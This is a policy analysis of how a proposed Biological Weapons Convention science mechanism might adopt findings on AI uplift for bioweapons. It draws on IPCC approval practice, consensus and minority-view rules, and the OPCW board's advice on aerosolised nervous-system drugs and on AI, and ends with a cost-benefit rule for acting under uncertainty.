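*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most systematic comparison of IPCC summaries before and after government approval. The summaries usually grew, by 17 to 53 per cent, and shrank only in exceptional cases, when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. Measures of reading ease improved for some summaries but not others. In the one summary that the researchers followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments, and these mainly improved clarity and rigour.

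Several of the researchers had helped run the IPCC working group on the effects of climate change, so they were not neutral. Their word count also cannot show whether a finding became weaker, since adding qualifications makes a sentence longer. But the study is good evidence that Berlin was unusual. It also suggests that much of the useful revision comes from written comments, which a BWC committee could collect without giving anyone a veto.

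Governments do not always remove alarming possibilities. In 2021, they approved a summary in which the IPCC wrote, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Oppenheimer and colleagues had wanted roughly this 14 years earlier.

Line-by-line reading can also catch real errors, as the BWC talks showed in August 2026. Since 2011, states had encouraged one another to report "at least biannually" on their cooperation in peaceful biology, which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, delegates checked the other five official languages and found that all of them referred to every other year. A finding that "AI doubled success" could be similarly ambiguous, since it could refer to odds or rates, and a government reader might well ask which was meant.

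The main benefit of government approval is that a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegation accepted. But governments that approve findings may still withhold support later. In October 2018, governments approved the IPCC's summary of its report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to note it. They did not manage to change the findings, though, and other governments could point out that all four had taken part in approving them.

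For the BWC, states' sense of ownership over the findings would matter a good deal, because they would have to pay for and act on any advice. It would matter much less if they got it by agreeing to a sentence that no government could disagree with.

### The minority-view clause

Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 text, the experts themselves would have to agree on each report, which would be "adopted by consensus, including different and any minority views". Governments would not have line-by-line control over the reports. The proposed regulations would apply a similar rule to all the mechanism's work, which would proceed by consensus while "reflecting divergent and minority views".

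The clause could mean that every member must accept the findings, with disagreements recorded only on lesser points, which would let any one member block a finding. It could also mean that every member must accept the report as a fair record of what the members think, including where they disagree. In that case, a member who objects to a finding can only insist that the report mention the objection.

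States have not settled which meaning they want. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes an inconclusive discussion in August 2025 of what consensus would mean in the mechanism's reports. By the following February, the second meaning had more support. Some delegations still called for consensus reports, but many of them accepted a "some say this, some say that" report, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some in the room, including the chair, also recognised that scientific judgements differ from political ones.

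Consensus works much better for uplift findings if members need only agree that the report is a fair record, rather than agree with every finding. Suppose 24 members of a 25-member committee accept that AI made novices more accurate on biology questions, and one does not. If all 25 must accept the finding, it would probably be weakened to "AI may affect novices' accuracy". If they need only accept the report as a fair record, the finding stays, with a note that one member disagreed.

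The clause would protect cautious and alarmed members alike. A member who believed that AI already helps state programmes could say so without persuading 24 colleagues, which is one answer to the problem Oppenheimer and colleagues described. At UNIDIR's August meeting, people with experience of other advisory bodies similarly said that openly recorded dissent can be a legitimate and often more useful outcome.

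Minority views are sometimes right. The American intelligence community's October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons included a dissent from Air Force intelligence, which did not believe that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents. Inspectors later found that the Air Force had been right, but the public version of the estimate had left out the dissent. A BWC report would need to keep each minority view beside the finding it disputes, in the summary as well as in the full text.

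### What the clause would not prevent

The October 2025 text does not require a dissenter to give reasons, cite evidence or disclose how many others agree. In a report that uses the phrases "some experts think" and "other experts think", a split of 24 to one looks the same as a split of 13 to 12. A member could reject a well-supported finding without giving a reason, and readers might then conclude that the science was evenly divided.

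Three additions would make this harder. The committee could publish how many members hold each view, without naming them, require dissenters to explain which evidence they read differently, and rate minority views for evidence and agreement on the same scale as the majority's. It could not rate a dissent that gave no reasons. A dissent about the novice trial might then read: "One of 25 members considers the result unreliable because ten people produced most of the data (limited evidence, low agreement)." That objection has some merit, and the reader can weigh it.

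Withholding names has the same drawback as keeping members' estimates private, but it matters less here, because readers can judge a reasoned objection without knowing who made it.

The clause also has no answer for a member who refuses to adopt the report at all. The IPCC's rules contain a fallback when consensus fails, but the BWC draft has none. A determined member could therefore accept the principle of minority views and still withhold agreement until the others deleted a finding. The more people who can do this, the likelier it becomes. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of blocking, the chance that at least one of n members would do so is:

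1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives 26 per cent for a temporary working group of 15, 40 per cent for the Reporting Committee of 25, and 98 per cent for a Review Group of 189. These figures are only illustrative, because real objections are not independent. Allied governments, for example, may nominate experts who think alike. The figures still show why it matters that the states have given the annual report to the Review Group.

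Larger committees also tend to agree on vaguer findings. Suppose that members' estimates of how much AI raised novices' success at a laboratory task follow a bell curve, with an average of 6 percentage points and a standard deviation of 3. In a group of 25, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0 and the highest about 12. If everyone insists on a range that includes their own estimate, the committee will report "between 0 and 12 points", although about two-thirds of the members would put the figure between 3 and 9. With 189 members and the same evidence, the range widens to about −2 to 14, and the finding becomes almost useless. The committee would do better to report the median and the spread of estimates.

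The best route for a precise finding may therefore be a temporary working group. Under the October 2025 text, a working group of up to 15 members would adopt its own report, and the chairperson would present it to the states' annual meeting. The larger bodies would receive the report but would not have to adopt it. If the states keep that arrangement, a finding on uplift could reach governments after only one round of consensus, among the people who know the studies best.

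Dilution would be hard to detect from outside because the mechanism would meet in closed sessions. The IPCC also negotiates without the press, but it lets accredited observers attend, and the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent reporting service, publishes accounts of who objected to what. These accounts let outsiders study meetings like the one in Berlin. Closed sessions are reasonable for a body that discusses weapons, but the mechanism could still publish its last draft beside the adopted text, after removing anything hazardous.

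### The unresolved question of consensus

The states have put off deciding how far consensus should apply. The chair set the issue aside in August 2026, but it still came up in the paragraphs under discussion. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, records delegates agreeing to a paragraph on renewing the mechanism but leaving the words "by consensus" for later. One of the unresolved phrases in the text on selecting the mechanism's chair and vice-chairs also concerned consensus.

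The renewal paragraph could influence findings years before anyone invokes it. If the mechanism needs a consensus decision to continue after each Review Conference, any one state can end it, so members who value it would have a reason to avoid findings that might offend even one state. CBW Events reported that in February some delegates preferred the opposite default, under which the mechanism would continue until a Review Conference decided by consensus to end it. Any one state could then block its closure.

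On 18 August, France suggested that delegates treat the decision rules of the science mechanism and the international cooperation mechanism as one problem. The chair replied that the group had tried that the year before, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session. He later set up small groups on several subjects, but none of the five that began work that week covered consensus. The newest draft in the CBW Events document list of 30 October was still Rev.7, from August, so the decision rules seem likely to remain unsettled until the December session.

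Iran weakened the outcomes of the last two Review Conferences by withholding consensus, and Russia stopped a plan to adopt the science mechanism early at a special conference, according to CBW Events. In August 2026, Russia repeatedly declined to accept wording on the mechanism, though it had stated no objection to it, because other delegations had not accepted an unrelated paragraph in the draft. Governments often link issues like this in negotiations, but if experts did the same, a finding about a laboratory trial could depend on a dispute about verification.

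Whether experts would behave like governments depends on how independent they are. France argued in August that the body should bring together independent scientists rather than repeat the exchange of national positions. Russia's delegate replied that the nominating government bears full responsibility for its expert, even though the expert serves in a personal capacity. India also stressed that states nominate the members. An expert whose government will answer for her views may find it hard to join a finding that the government dislikes.

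### Other ways to adopt a report

The states could choose a different rule, and other bodies provide several models.

| Rule | Example | Who can stop a finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | IPCC | In practice, any government |
| Experts agree, with minority views recorded | BWC draft | Any member, if every member must accept the findings |
| Experts vote when they cannot agree | IARC | A majority of the experts |
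| A chair or lead writer decides | *International AI Safety Report* | The chair or writers |
| An appointed panel reports without government approval | UN scientific panel on AI | The panel |

Voting prevents a single member from blocking a finding. In 2015, a majority of an IARC working group of 22 experts judged that there was sufficient evidence that processed meat causes bowel cancer. IARC published the classification and disclosed that it rested on a majority. A disclosed majority finding is more informative than a unanimous text that has been softened to win agreement. But a vote of 13 to 12 on uplift would look like a decision even though the experts were divided. Voting also rewards governments that organise a bloc of nominees. Many BWC states would resist voting, although the Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to vote when consensus fails.

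A chair's report is the easiest to produce. The BWC's expert meetings between 2018 and 2020 had to reach any conclusions by consensus, and their official output was "a factual report reflecting [their] deliberations", in the words of a decision reprinted by the United Nations (2019). The chairs added summaries under their own responsibility. Because no state had to agree to these summaries, they could be frank, but any state could also ignore them.

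The word "factual" came up again in February 2026, when delegates distinguished "factual" from "substantive" reports that the new mechanism might produce but did not clearly define either term. In CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), Guthrie inferred from their comments that a "substantive" report would contain conclusions and recommendations, while a "factual" one would be a shorter summary that included the differing views. A factual report would have no findings to dilute, but each government would have to work out for itself why the uplift studies differ, a task meant for the mechanism.

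The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, separates the experts from the governments more clearly. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary report, which governments discuss but do not approve line by line. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under BWC rules, either country could have blocked the appointments. The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it could probably assess how much AI helps a novice but not how much it helps a state weapons programme.

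Approving only the summary, as the IPCC does, at least protects the rest of the report. In autumn 2025, governments could not agree on a summary of the seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme's main assessment. The programme published the full report in December without one, so readers could still see the evidence and the authors' conclusions. A BWC committee that had to adopt its whole report by consensus could end up with nothing to publish.

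The smallest useful change to the BWC draft would be a fallback like the IPCC's. If members could not agree by the end of their second meeting of the year, the report would go to the states anyway, listing each position, how many members held it and why. Every member would keep the right to disagree, so states that care about consensus would lose little except the power to stop publication, though some may value consensus mainly for that power. Under the October 2025 text, the Review Conference or the annual meeting could add such a rule to the regulations later, but probably only by consensus.

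## The chemical weapons precedent on drugs that act on the nervous system

In December 2021, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) voted on whether police may release into the air drugs that act on the brain and spinal cord, such as the painkiller fentanyl. Their scientific advisers had largely answered that question years earlier. These advisers sit on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which runs the treaty. The board is probably the closest existing model for the body that the BWC states are negotiating.

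### The Moscow siege and the law-enforcement exemption

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. Three days later, Russian forces released a drug into the building to make everyone inside unconscious, then stormed it. According to a US State Department statement carried in the Lokmat Times article *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 129 hostages died. (These drugs are not nerve agents, despite the headline.) Most of them died from the effects of the drug, which Russia's health minister said was based on a derivative of fentanyl.

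The CWC bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity suit that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Russia could therefore argue that using a drug to end a hostage-taking was legal.

Governments and lawyers disagreed about how far this exemption went. On a narrow reading, police may use only riot control agents such as tear gas, which briefly irritate the eyes and airways. On a broad reading, the word "including" shows that riot control is only one example of law enforcement, so police may use other toxic chemicals. The broad reading would let a government develop drugs for war and describe them as police equipment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, wanted the 2008 Review Conference to create a working group on the meaning of "law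 enforcement". It also wanted states to declare all the toxic chemicals they kept for that purpose.

### What the Board advised

The OPCW's Director-General appoints the Board's 25 members from candidates that governments nominate. The members advise the Director-General, who passes their reports to the states, but governments do not approve the text.

In April 2003, six months after the siege, the Board said it was "unlikely from a scientific point of view" that anyone would find a safe enough compound, according to the OPCW's *Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017), which collects the Board's statements on the subject. In 2008 the Board was slightly more open to the possibility, and noted that new compounds might suit the purpose better. Two years later it reviewed the history since the 1950s and found that nobody had discovered a chemical that could incapacitate people almost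 instantly, for some hours, without risk to their health.

Its fullest explanation came in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012). Pharmacologists often describe a drug's safety with a ratio:

safety ratio = dose that kills half of recipients / dose that works in half of recipients

A drug with a high ratio can be safe in a hospital, where an anaesthetist measures each patient's dose and watches their breathing. The Board pointed out that the safety margin can become very small when the drug is released into the air, because people receive uneven doses, respond differently and have to lose consciousness quickly.

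Suppose a hypothetical drug has a ratio of 20, some people in a room breathe in ten times as much as others, and the most sensitive people die from a third of the typical lethal dose. The margin falls to 20 / (10 × 3), or about 0.7. A release just strong enough to affect the people who breathe in the least would kill the most sensitive of those who breathe in the most.

The Board had limited evidence. It relied on published research and on briefings about three international meetings, two of them organised by the International Committee of the Red Cross. All the candidate drugs it knew of came from research programmes of the 1960s to 1980s, and it had no technical information on specific modern candidates. Companies' published toxicity figures often came from small rodents, and the Board warned that these might not predict toxicity in people, especially for fentanyl-type drugs. These gaps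 would have made it hard to predict how many people a given release would kill. They mattered less for the Board's conclusion, because uneven doses and differences between people would shrink the safety margin of almost any drug.

The Director-General also asked the narrower question of which chemicals might count as riot control agents under the treaty. The Board answered in 2014 that 17 of the 59 chemicals it considered met the definition, and it kept the same list after reviewing newer research in 2017. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), the Board concluded that drugs that act on the central nervous system did not meet the definition. It also noted that police use of such drugs had caused deaths and permanent harm.

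The Board did not say whether the law-enforcement exemption covered these drugs anyway, writing that the issue was "now in the policy domain". Deciding that a drug falls outside a treaty definition is partly a legal judgement, but this definition depends mostly on what a chemical does to people and how soon the effects disappear, which scientists can assess.

In 2012 the Board called the technical discussion exhaustive, but offered to continue if someone supplied information about specific drugs or ways of dispersing them. By 2018 it saw "no value in revisiting this topic", because the facts had not changed. The blunter statement was useful because it made it harder for a government to claim that it was waiting for the science.

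### From advice to a decision

States still took years to act. At the Third Review Conference in 2013, Switzerland started what CBW Events called the most extensive debate on the subject since the treaty took effect in 1997, but the final document did not mention it. Andrew Williams reported for the news site SciDev.Net that, according to participants, a key paragraph had been dropped. The Fourth Review Conference, in 2018, ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of disputes on other subjects.

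In October 2019, supporters of a ban submitted a draft decision to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Russia responded in 2020 with a paper asking for an "extensive study" first. According to Dando (2020), a British specialist in chemical and biological weapons, Russia wanted the study to begin by clarifying the use of riot control agents and agreeing on terms. Russia had a point about terms, since the Board had noted that "law enforcement" and "incapacitants" had no agreed definitions. But the Board had already considered the technical question for more than a decade, so a new study would mostly have caused delay.

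The Executive Council recommended the decision in March 2021, and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, took it up that December. Under the CWC, states should settle matters of substance by consensus if they can. If they cannot, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists every state that voted. Eighty-five voted in favour, 33 abstained and ten voted against: Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. Syria joined Iran, China and Russia in a statement on the draft but could not vote because the conference had suspended its voting rights that April.

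Abstentions do not count as votes under the CWC, so the decision passed with 89 per cent. If they had counted, the 85 votes in favour would have been 66.4 per cent of 128, one vote short of two-thirds. The State of Palestine (2021) explained that it had abstained over a procedural principle and did not object to prohibiting this use of the drugs. The six members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's military alliance, split evenly. Armenia, which had spoken for all six, abstained along with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, while Belarus, Russia and Tajikistan voted against.

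In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the states agreed that releasing these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. They quoted the Board's 2018 finding that, as an aerosol, the drugs "can have a very low safety margin". The decision does not affect other permitted uses, such as medicine. The State Department's claim that the vote effectively ended the law enforcement exemption was too broad, because police may still use tear gas.

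The states also recognised that their decision depended on current science. They asked the Director-General to have the Board keep the subject under review and report on it at least at every Review Conference. The Board had wanted to stop discussing the subject, but it was considering the drugs again the following year (OPCW, 2022).

A majority decision also has weaknesses. Opponents can argue that other states cannot change what a treaty means for them without their agreement. Russia, whose action in 2002 had prompted the dispute, voted against the decision. The US government's *Condition 10 C Report*, which assesses compliance with the treaty, acknowledges that the American-led effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. A state could therefore have voted against the decision without disputing the Board's science.

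### What the BWC could copy

BWC states could copy how CWC states divided the work. The Scientific Advisory Board reported what the drugs do and whether they fit a technical definition, and governments decided what the treaty allowed. The Board did not have to negotiate its safety finding with 193 governments, and states that disliked the decision could not remove the finding from the Board's report.

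The BWC equivalent would be a narrow question about uplift, such as "Did the AI models available in mid-2025 raise novices' success rates on these laboratory tasks?" This is much closer to the question the OPCW's Board answered than "Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?", which is too broad. The evidence would support only a cautious answer to the narrow question. A working group could also say with some confidence whether models outscore virologists on a particular test, but that answer would be less useful to a government.

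Clear advice does not guarantee action, even where states can vote. The decision came nineteen years after the siege and nine years after the Board had called the technical discussion exhaustive. Another recommendation has had less success. In 1998 a majority of the Board advised that the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals should treat the salt of a listed chemical in the same way as the chemical itself. Government experts did not support this in 2000 or 2004, and the Board was still repeating the advice in 2012.

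BWC parties would probably find it harder still to turn advice into a decision, because they work by consensus. Russia, China and Iran are all parties, and under consensus any one of them could have blocked the 2021 decision. A BWC body could publish an equally clear finding, especially if its rules let members record disagreement, but the states could not vote to act on it.

### Where the comparison with uplift breaks down

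A drug's toxicity is much easier to measure than uplift. The safety ratio varies between species and between people, but it describes the drug, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. Uplift depends on the user, the task and the comparison group as well as the AI model. The Board could also learn from a real event in which a government used such a drug on hundreds of people, but there is no publicly documented biological attack in which AI clearly helped the attacker.

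The Board could reason about drugs it had never tested, because a room full of people will never receive equal doses. Uplift research has no equally strong argument. The need for hands-on skill comes closest, but specialists still disagree about how much of that skill AI can supply.

The facts about the drugs also changed slowly. The Board gave nearly the same advice in 2018 as in 2012, and the states could still rely on it in 2021. By contrast, OpenAI took only 17 months to go from reporting "at most a mild uplift" to expecting models in its high-risk category. If a BWC body reported on uplift at the end of 2028 and governments took nine years to respond, they would act in 2037 on evidence about AI systems that hardly anyone still used. A review clause like the one in the 2021 decision would therefore be even more useful for AI than it was for drugs.

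The Board's treatment of Novichok nerve agents is a closer parallel to uplift, because the evidence was poor. A former Soviet scientist had described these weapons in a 2008 book, but peer-reviewed research had not confirmed their existence or properties. In 2012 the Board wrote that it was "not in a position to make further comments". In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman died that July after contact with the poison. States added Novichok agents to the treaty's lists in 2019.

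The Board's 2012 statement was accurate, but it did little to help governments decide how worried to be. The Board could also have said how plausible it found the book's account and what evidence would confirm or refute it. A BWC committee would often face the same problem with state programmes, where secrecy may prevent good evidence from ever appearing.

### The Board's work on AI

The Board has since examined AI directly. After a conference in Morocco in October 2024, it recommended a temporary working group, which the Director-General set up with a mandate from 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 members from universities, industry and the armed forces. The European Union and the United States helped pay for its work, and China hosted its second meeting in Shanghai in June 2025 (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). This cooperation is encouraging for the BWC, where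 the same governments would have to tolerate a group on AI.

In its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the group concluded that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry most relevant to the treaty. Tools that help chemists plan their work could also let people design harmful chemicals faster or with less expertise. The group paid particular attention to automated laboratories, which might reduce the need for hands-on skill and so change the signs that inspectors look for.

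These are reasonable warnings, but they do not measure uplift. The group's terms of reference included what AI lets people do that they could not do before, which is close to the question a BWC body would face. In its executive summary, the group answered mostly with "could" and "may", without estimates or confidence ratings. A reader cannot tell from the summary whether the group thought AI helps an untrained person a little or a great deal.

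The group was more specific about what the OPCW should do. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation of the report, lists its 16 recommendations. Half of them concern verification, staff and training, including AI tools for checking the declarations that states submit. To address misuse, the group wanted the OPCW to develop warning signs and to keep a list of companies that sell AI software for planning chemical synthesis, giving priority to those that do not verify their users. These steps would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be modest.

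Hotchkiss and Mousannif stressed that the assessment was purely scientific and technical and that political considerations were for the Director-General and the states. The Board had made the same distinction in 2018. Unlike the Board's advice on nervous-system drugs, however, the group's advice on AI included a warning that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient." The group recommended continued monitoring.

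The group delivered its final report about 15 months after its mandate began, and the Director-General could create it without every government's approval. The BWC has no Director-General, and under its October 2025 draft a single state could stop a working group on AI before it met.

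## Advice when the evidence is inconclusive

Even if a BWC committee answers every narrow question about uplift as well as the research allows, governments may still be unsure what to do. Nobody has measured how much AI helps a state programme, and the best laboratory evidence on novices concerns models that developers have since replaced. Governments still have to decide whether to tighten laboratory security, screen synthetic DNA orders or regulate AI developers, and delaying these decisions also has consequences.

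People disagree mainly about who has to prove their case. Supporters of precaution would act against a possible serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. Their opponents think whoever claims a risk should first show that it is real.

### Precaution in the Rio Declaration

The idea of precaution dates back at least to German environmental law of the 1970s. GDRC's commentary *The Rio Declaration* credits Principle 15 of the *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* with making it a global standard. The principle bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify delaying cost-effective environmental protection when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Canada later wrote this definition into its Environmental Protection Act, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

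Principle 15 is weaker than its reputation suggests. It removes one excuse for delay but does not require anyone to act. A government can still decide that a measure costs too much, and people who want action still have to argue for it.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, holds that the proponent of an activity should bear that burden, not the public. Applied to AI, this would require a developer to show that a model gave no meaningful uplift before releasing it. No trial so far could have shown that. Even the Active Site trial did not rule out that AI more than doubled novices' success.

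The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out a logical problem with strong versions of the precautionary principle. Precautionary measures carry risks of their own, so a rule against every unproven risk would forbid both adopting a measure and not adopting it. An AI filter that stops an attacker may also stop someone working on a vaccine, and nobody can prove that this will do no harm.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health has a more practical version, which lets a government restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. This suits AI well because evidence about particular models goes out of date quickly. Neither text governs biological weapons, though. Article IV of the BWC requires "any necessary measures"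 without specifying how sure a government must be that they are necessary.

### The burden of proof

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim a risk. They opened their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They considered the research available in 2024 young and often speculative. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps towards an attack, and warned governments against requiring tests of doubtful validity. They also wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Some worked at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which could gain from lighter regulation, but others worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

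The paper described the studies fairly but drew too strong a conclusion from them. The RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to detect a modest effect, so they could not show that AI "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. Within seven months of the paper's publication, Anthropic and OpenAI had both become more cautious about their own models, but they did so because of uncertainty, so their caution is not proof of uplift either.

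*How to solve AI biosecurity* opens with a 2023 visit to the White House by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector. He brought a box of test tubes holding ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. This is good evidence that a chatbot could provide dangerous information, but weak evidence of uplift, because Casagrande was an expert and had no comparison group using a search engine.

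Sagan's maxim is about what to believe, so it doesn't settle what a government should do. Householders buy fire insurance without evidence that their houses are about to burn. Similarly, a government could be right to spend money on reducing the risk even if Peppin and colleagues are right that scientists should not announce a large one.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, raised a different objection, that governments would not agree on limits even if the risk were real. He argued that nuclear arms agreements were possible because the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear. He saw no such fear of AI, since Russia's thinking was unclear and China seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development. He also argued that each additional participant makes agreement harder, and that controls on biology tend to restrict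 too much because so much equipment has peaceful uses, as when earlier efforts considered restricting breweries.

His point about participants is strong, as the BWC talks have shown, but his history is less reliable. He wrote that nobody had used biological weapons except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the 2001 anthrax letters and Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War.

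R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks without a signed agreement, because treaties can reward the party that breaks them. Its example is the naval limits agreed after the First World War. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is an obvious parallel. The argument applies to limits on what governments build, but much less to protection against terrorists, because a country that guards its own laboratories is safer even if its rivals do nothing.

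Nobody seems to have answered Lewis by name, but others read the same situation differently. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw an opportunity to strengthen the BWC when President Trump proposed an AI verification system at the United Nations. But in August 2026 the American delegation in Geneva questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. In September, *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, urged the American and Chinese presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons immediately if the AI companies' reports were correct. The two governments agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI. This weakens Lewis's claim that China was unwilling to talk seriously, although agreeing to a dialogue falls far short of agreeing on controls.

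Lewis's objections are mostly to a new agreement, so a report that governments can use when writing their own laws would avoid most of them.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule makes the disagreement about proof easier to examine. A government should adopt a measure if:

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost

The probability is the chance of the harm if the government does nothing, and the loss is how bad the harm would be. The share averted is the fraction of the expected loss that the measure would prevent. The loss and the cost have to be in the same units and cover the same period.

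Suppose that the loss is 100, the measure would avert a quarter of it, and the cost is 1. The government should act if the probability is above this threshold:

cost / (loss × share averted) = 1 / (100 × 0.25) = 4 per cent

An assessor who puts the probability at 1 per cent would reject the measure because its expected benefit is only 0.25, while one who puts it at 8 per cent would accept it because the expected benefit is 2. Their disagreement affects the decision. Two other assessors who put it at 5 and 20 per cent are further apart, but both would accept the measure, so a committee need not use its few meeting days to reconcile their estimates.

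Whether a disagreement matters depends on the measure, as this table shows for four possible costs.

| Cost | Threshold | Assessor says 1% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 1 | 4% | Do not act | Act | Act | Act |
| 1.5 | 6% | Do not act | Do not act | Act | Act |
| 2.5 | 10% | Do not act | Do not act | Do not act | Act |

Under the rule, a government that insisted on being 95 per cent sure of the harm before acting would be treating the measure as though it cost 0.95 × 100 × 0.25, or almost 24. Few people would put the cost of screening DNA orders at nearly a quarter of the damage from a biological attack.

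The probability in the rule has to be the chance of actual harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes large measured gains in access to information, but low and uncertain gains across the whole chain of steps leading to an attack. A government that based the probability on gains in access to information would greatly overstate the benefit of acting.

Realistic probabilities are much lower than those in the table. Righetti's median reviewer put the annual risk of a small group starting an epidemic at 0.1 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with strong help from AI. If a measure averted a quarter of the loss from an epidemic, it would be justified at 0.6 per cent only if that loss were more than about 670 times the measure's annual cost, and at 0.1 per cent only if it were more than 4,000 times. An epidemic that killed tens of thousands of people could easily meet these thresholds for a cheap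 measure, but perhaps not for an expensive one.

The share of the loss that a measure would avert may be even harder to estimate. If the measure in the example averted a tenth of the loss instead of a quarter, the threshold would rise from 4 to 10 per cent. Uplift trials do not measure this share, and few researchers have tested how well the proposed safeguards would work against a determined attacker.

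The way a committee combines its members' estimates can also change the answer. If 13 of 25 members estimate 1 per cent and 12 estimate 8, the median is 1 per cent and the average is 4.4. With a threshold of 4 per cent, the committee would wait if it used the median and act if it used the average. The rule calls for the average if all the members are equally credible, even though extreme estimates affect the median less.

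Better evidence is worth paying for when it could change the decision. Suppose that 1 and 8 per cent are equally likely to be right. Acting at once has an expected net benefit of 0.045 × 25 − 1, or about 0.13. If a study could reveal the true figure in time, the government would act only in the 8 per cent case, and the expected net benefit would be 0.5 × (0.08 × 25 − 1), or 0.5. The study would be worth up to about 0.37, more than a third of the cost of the measure. This is a good argument for research, but a weaker one for delay if the government can drop the measure later.

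### Article X and the cost of precaution

Precaution has an unusual drawback under the BWC, because the treaty provides for access to biology as well as banning its use as a weapon. Under Article X, the parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and to implement the treaty in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. Many developing countries regard these commitments as what they receive in return for joining, which is why transfer controls are so contested.

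The subject proved sensitive at the August 2026 session. The chair at first kept trade and financial sanctions out of the main meeting and asked India and Norway to lead private talks on them. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the talks had "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone" for a compromise. On the last day, delegates accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had agreed, but part of it remained open.

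Delegates also reordered the draft so that the decision on the science mechanism matched the one on a parallel mechanism for international cooperation. States that came to see the science body as a source of reasons for refusing exports could respond by blocking either mechanism.

Restrictions on AI models raise the same problem. A laboratory in a country with few virologists could gain more from an AI model than a well-staffed one, for the same reason that a novice might gain more than an expert. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology there, hoped that AI would speed the discovery of treatments and reduce the time and resources needed to develop them. Legitimate users lose more from a model's refusals when the uplift is stronger.

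Higher uplift therefore does not automatically strengthen the case for a broad restriction. Suppose a better model doubles both the probability of harm, from 2 to 4 per cent, and the cost of the restriction to legitimate users, from 0.6 to 1.2. If the loss and the share averted stay the same, the benefit rises from 0.5 to 1, which is still less than the cost. A narrower measure that averted the same share at a cost of 0.6 would now be worth adopting.

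The cost also falls unevenly. If the probability is 8 per cent, the measure that costs 1 has a benefit of 2. Suppose importing countries bear 80 per cent of the cost and receive 30 per cent of the benefit. They would pay 0.8 for a benefit of 0.6, and any one of them could block the measure under consensus. Exporting countries would gain 1.2 after paying their share, so they could give the importers 0.3 for laboratories or training and both groups would still benefit. The states are already negotiating a trust fund for cooperation, but it would depend on voluntary contributions.

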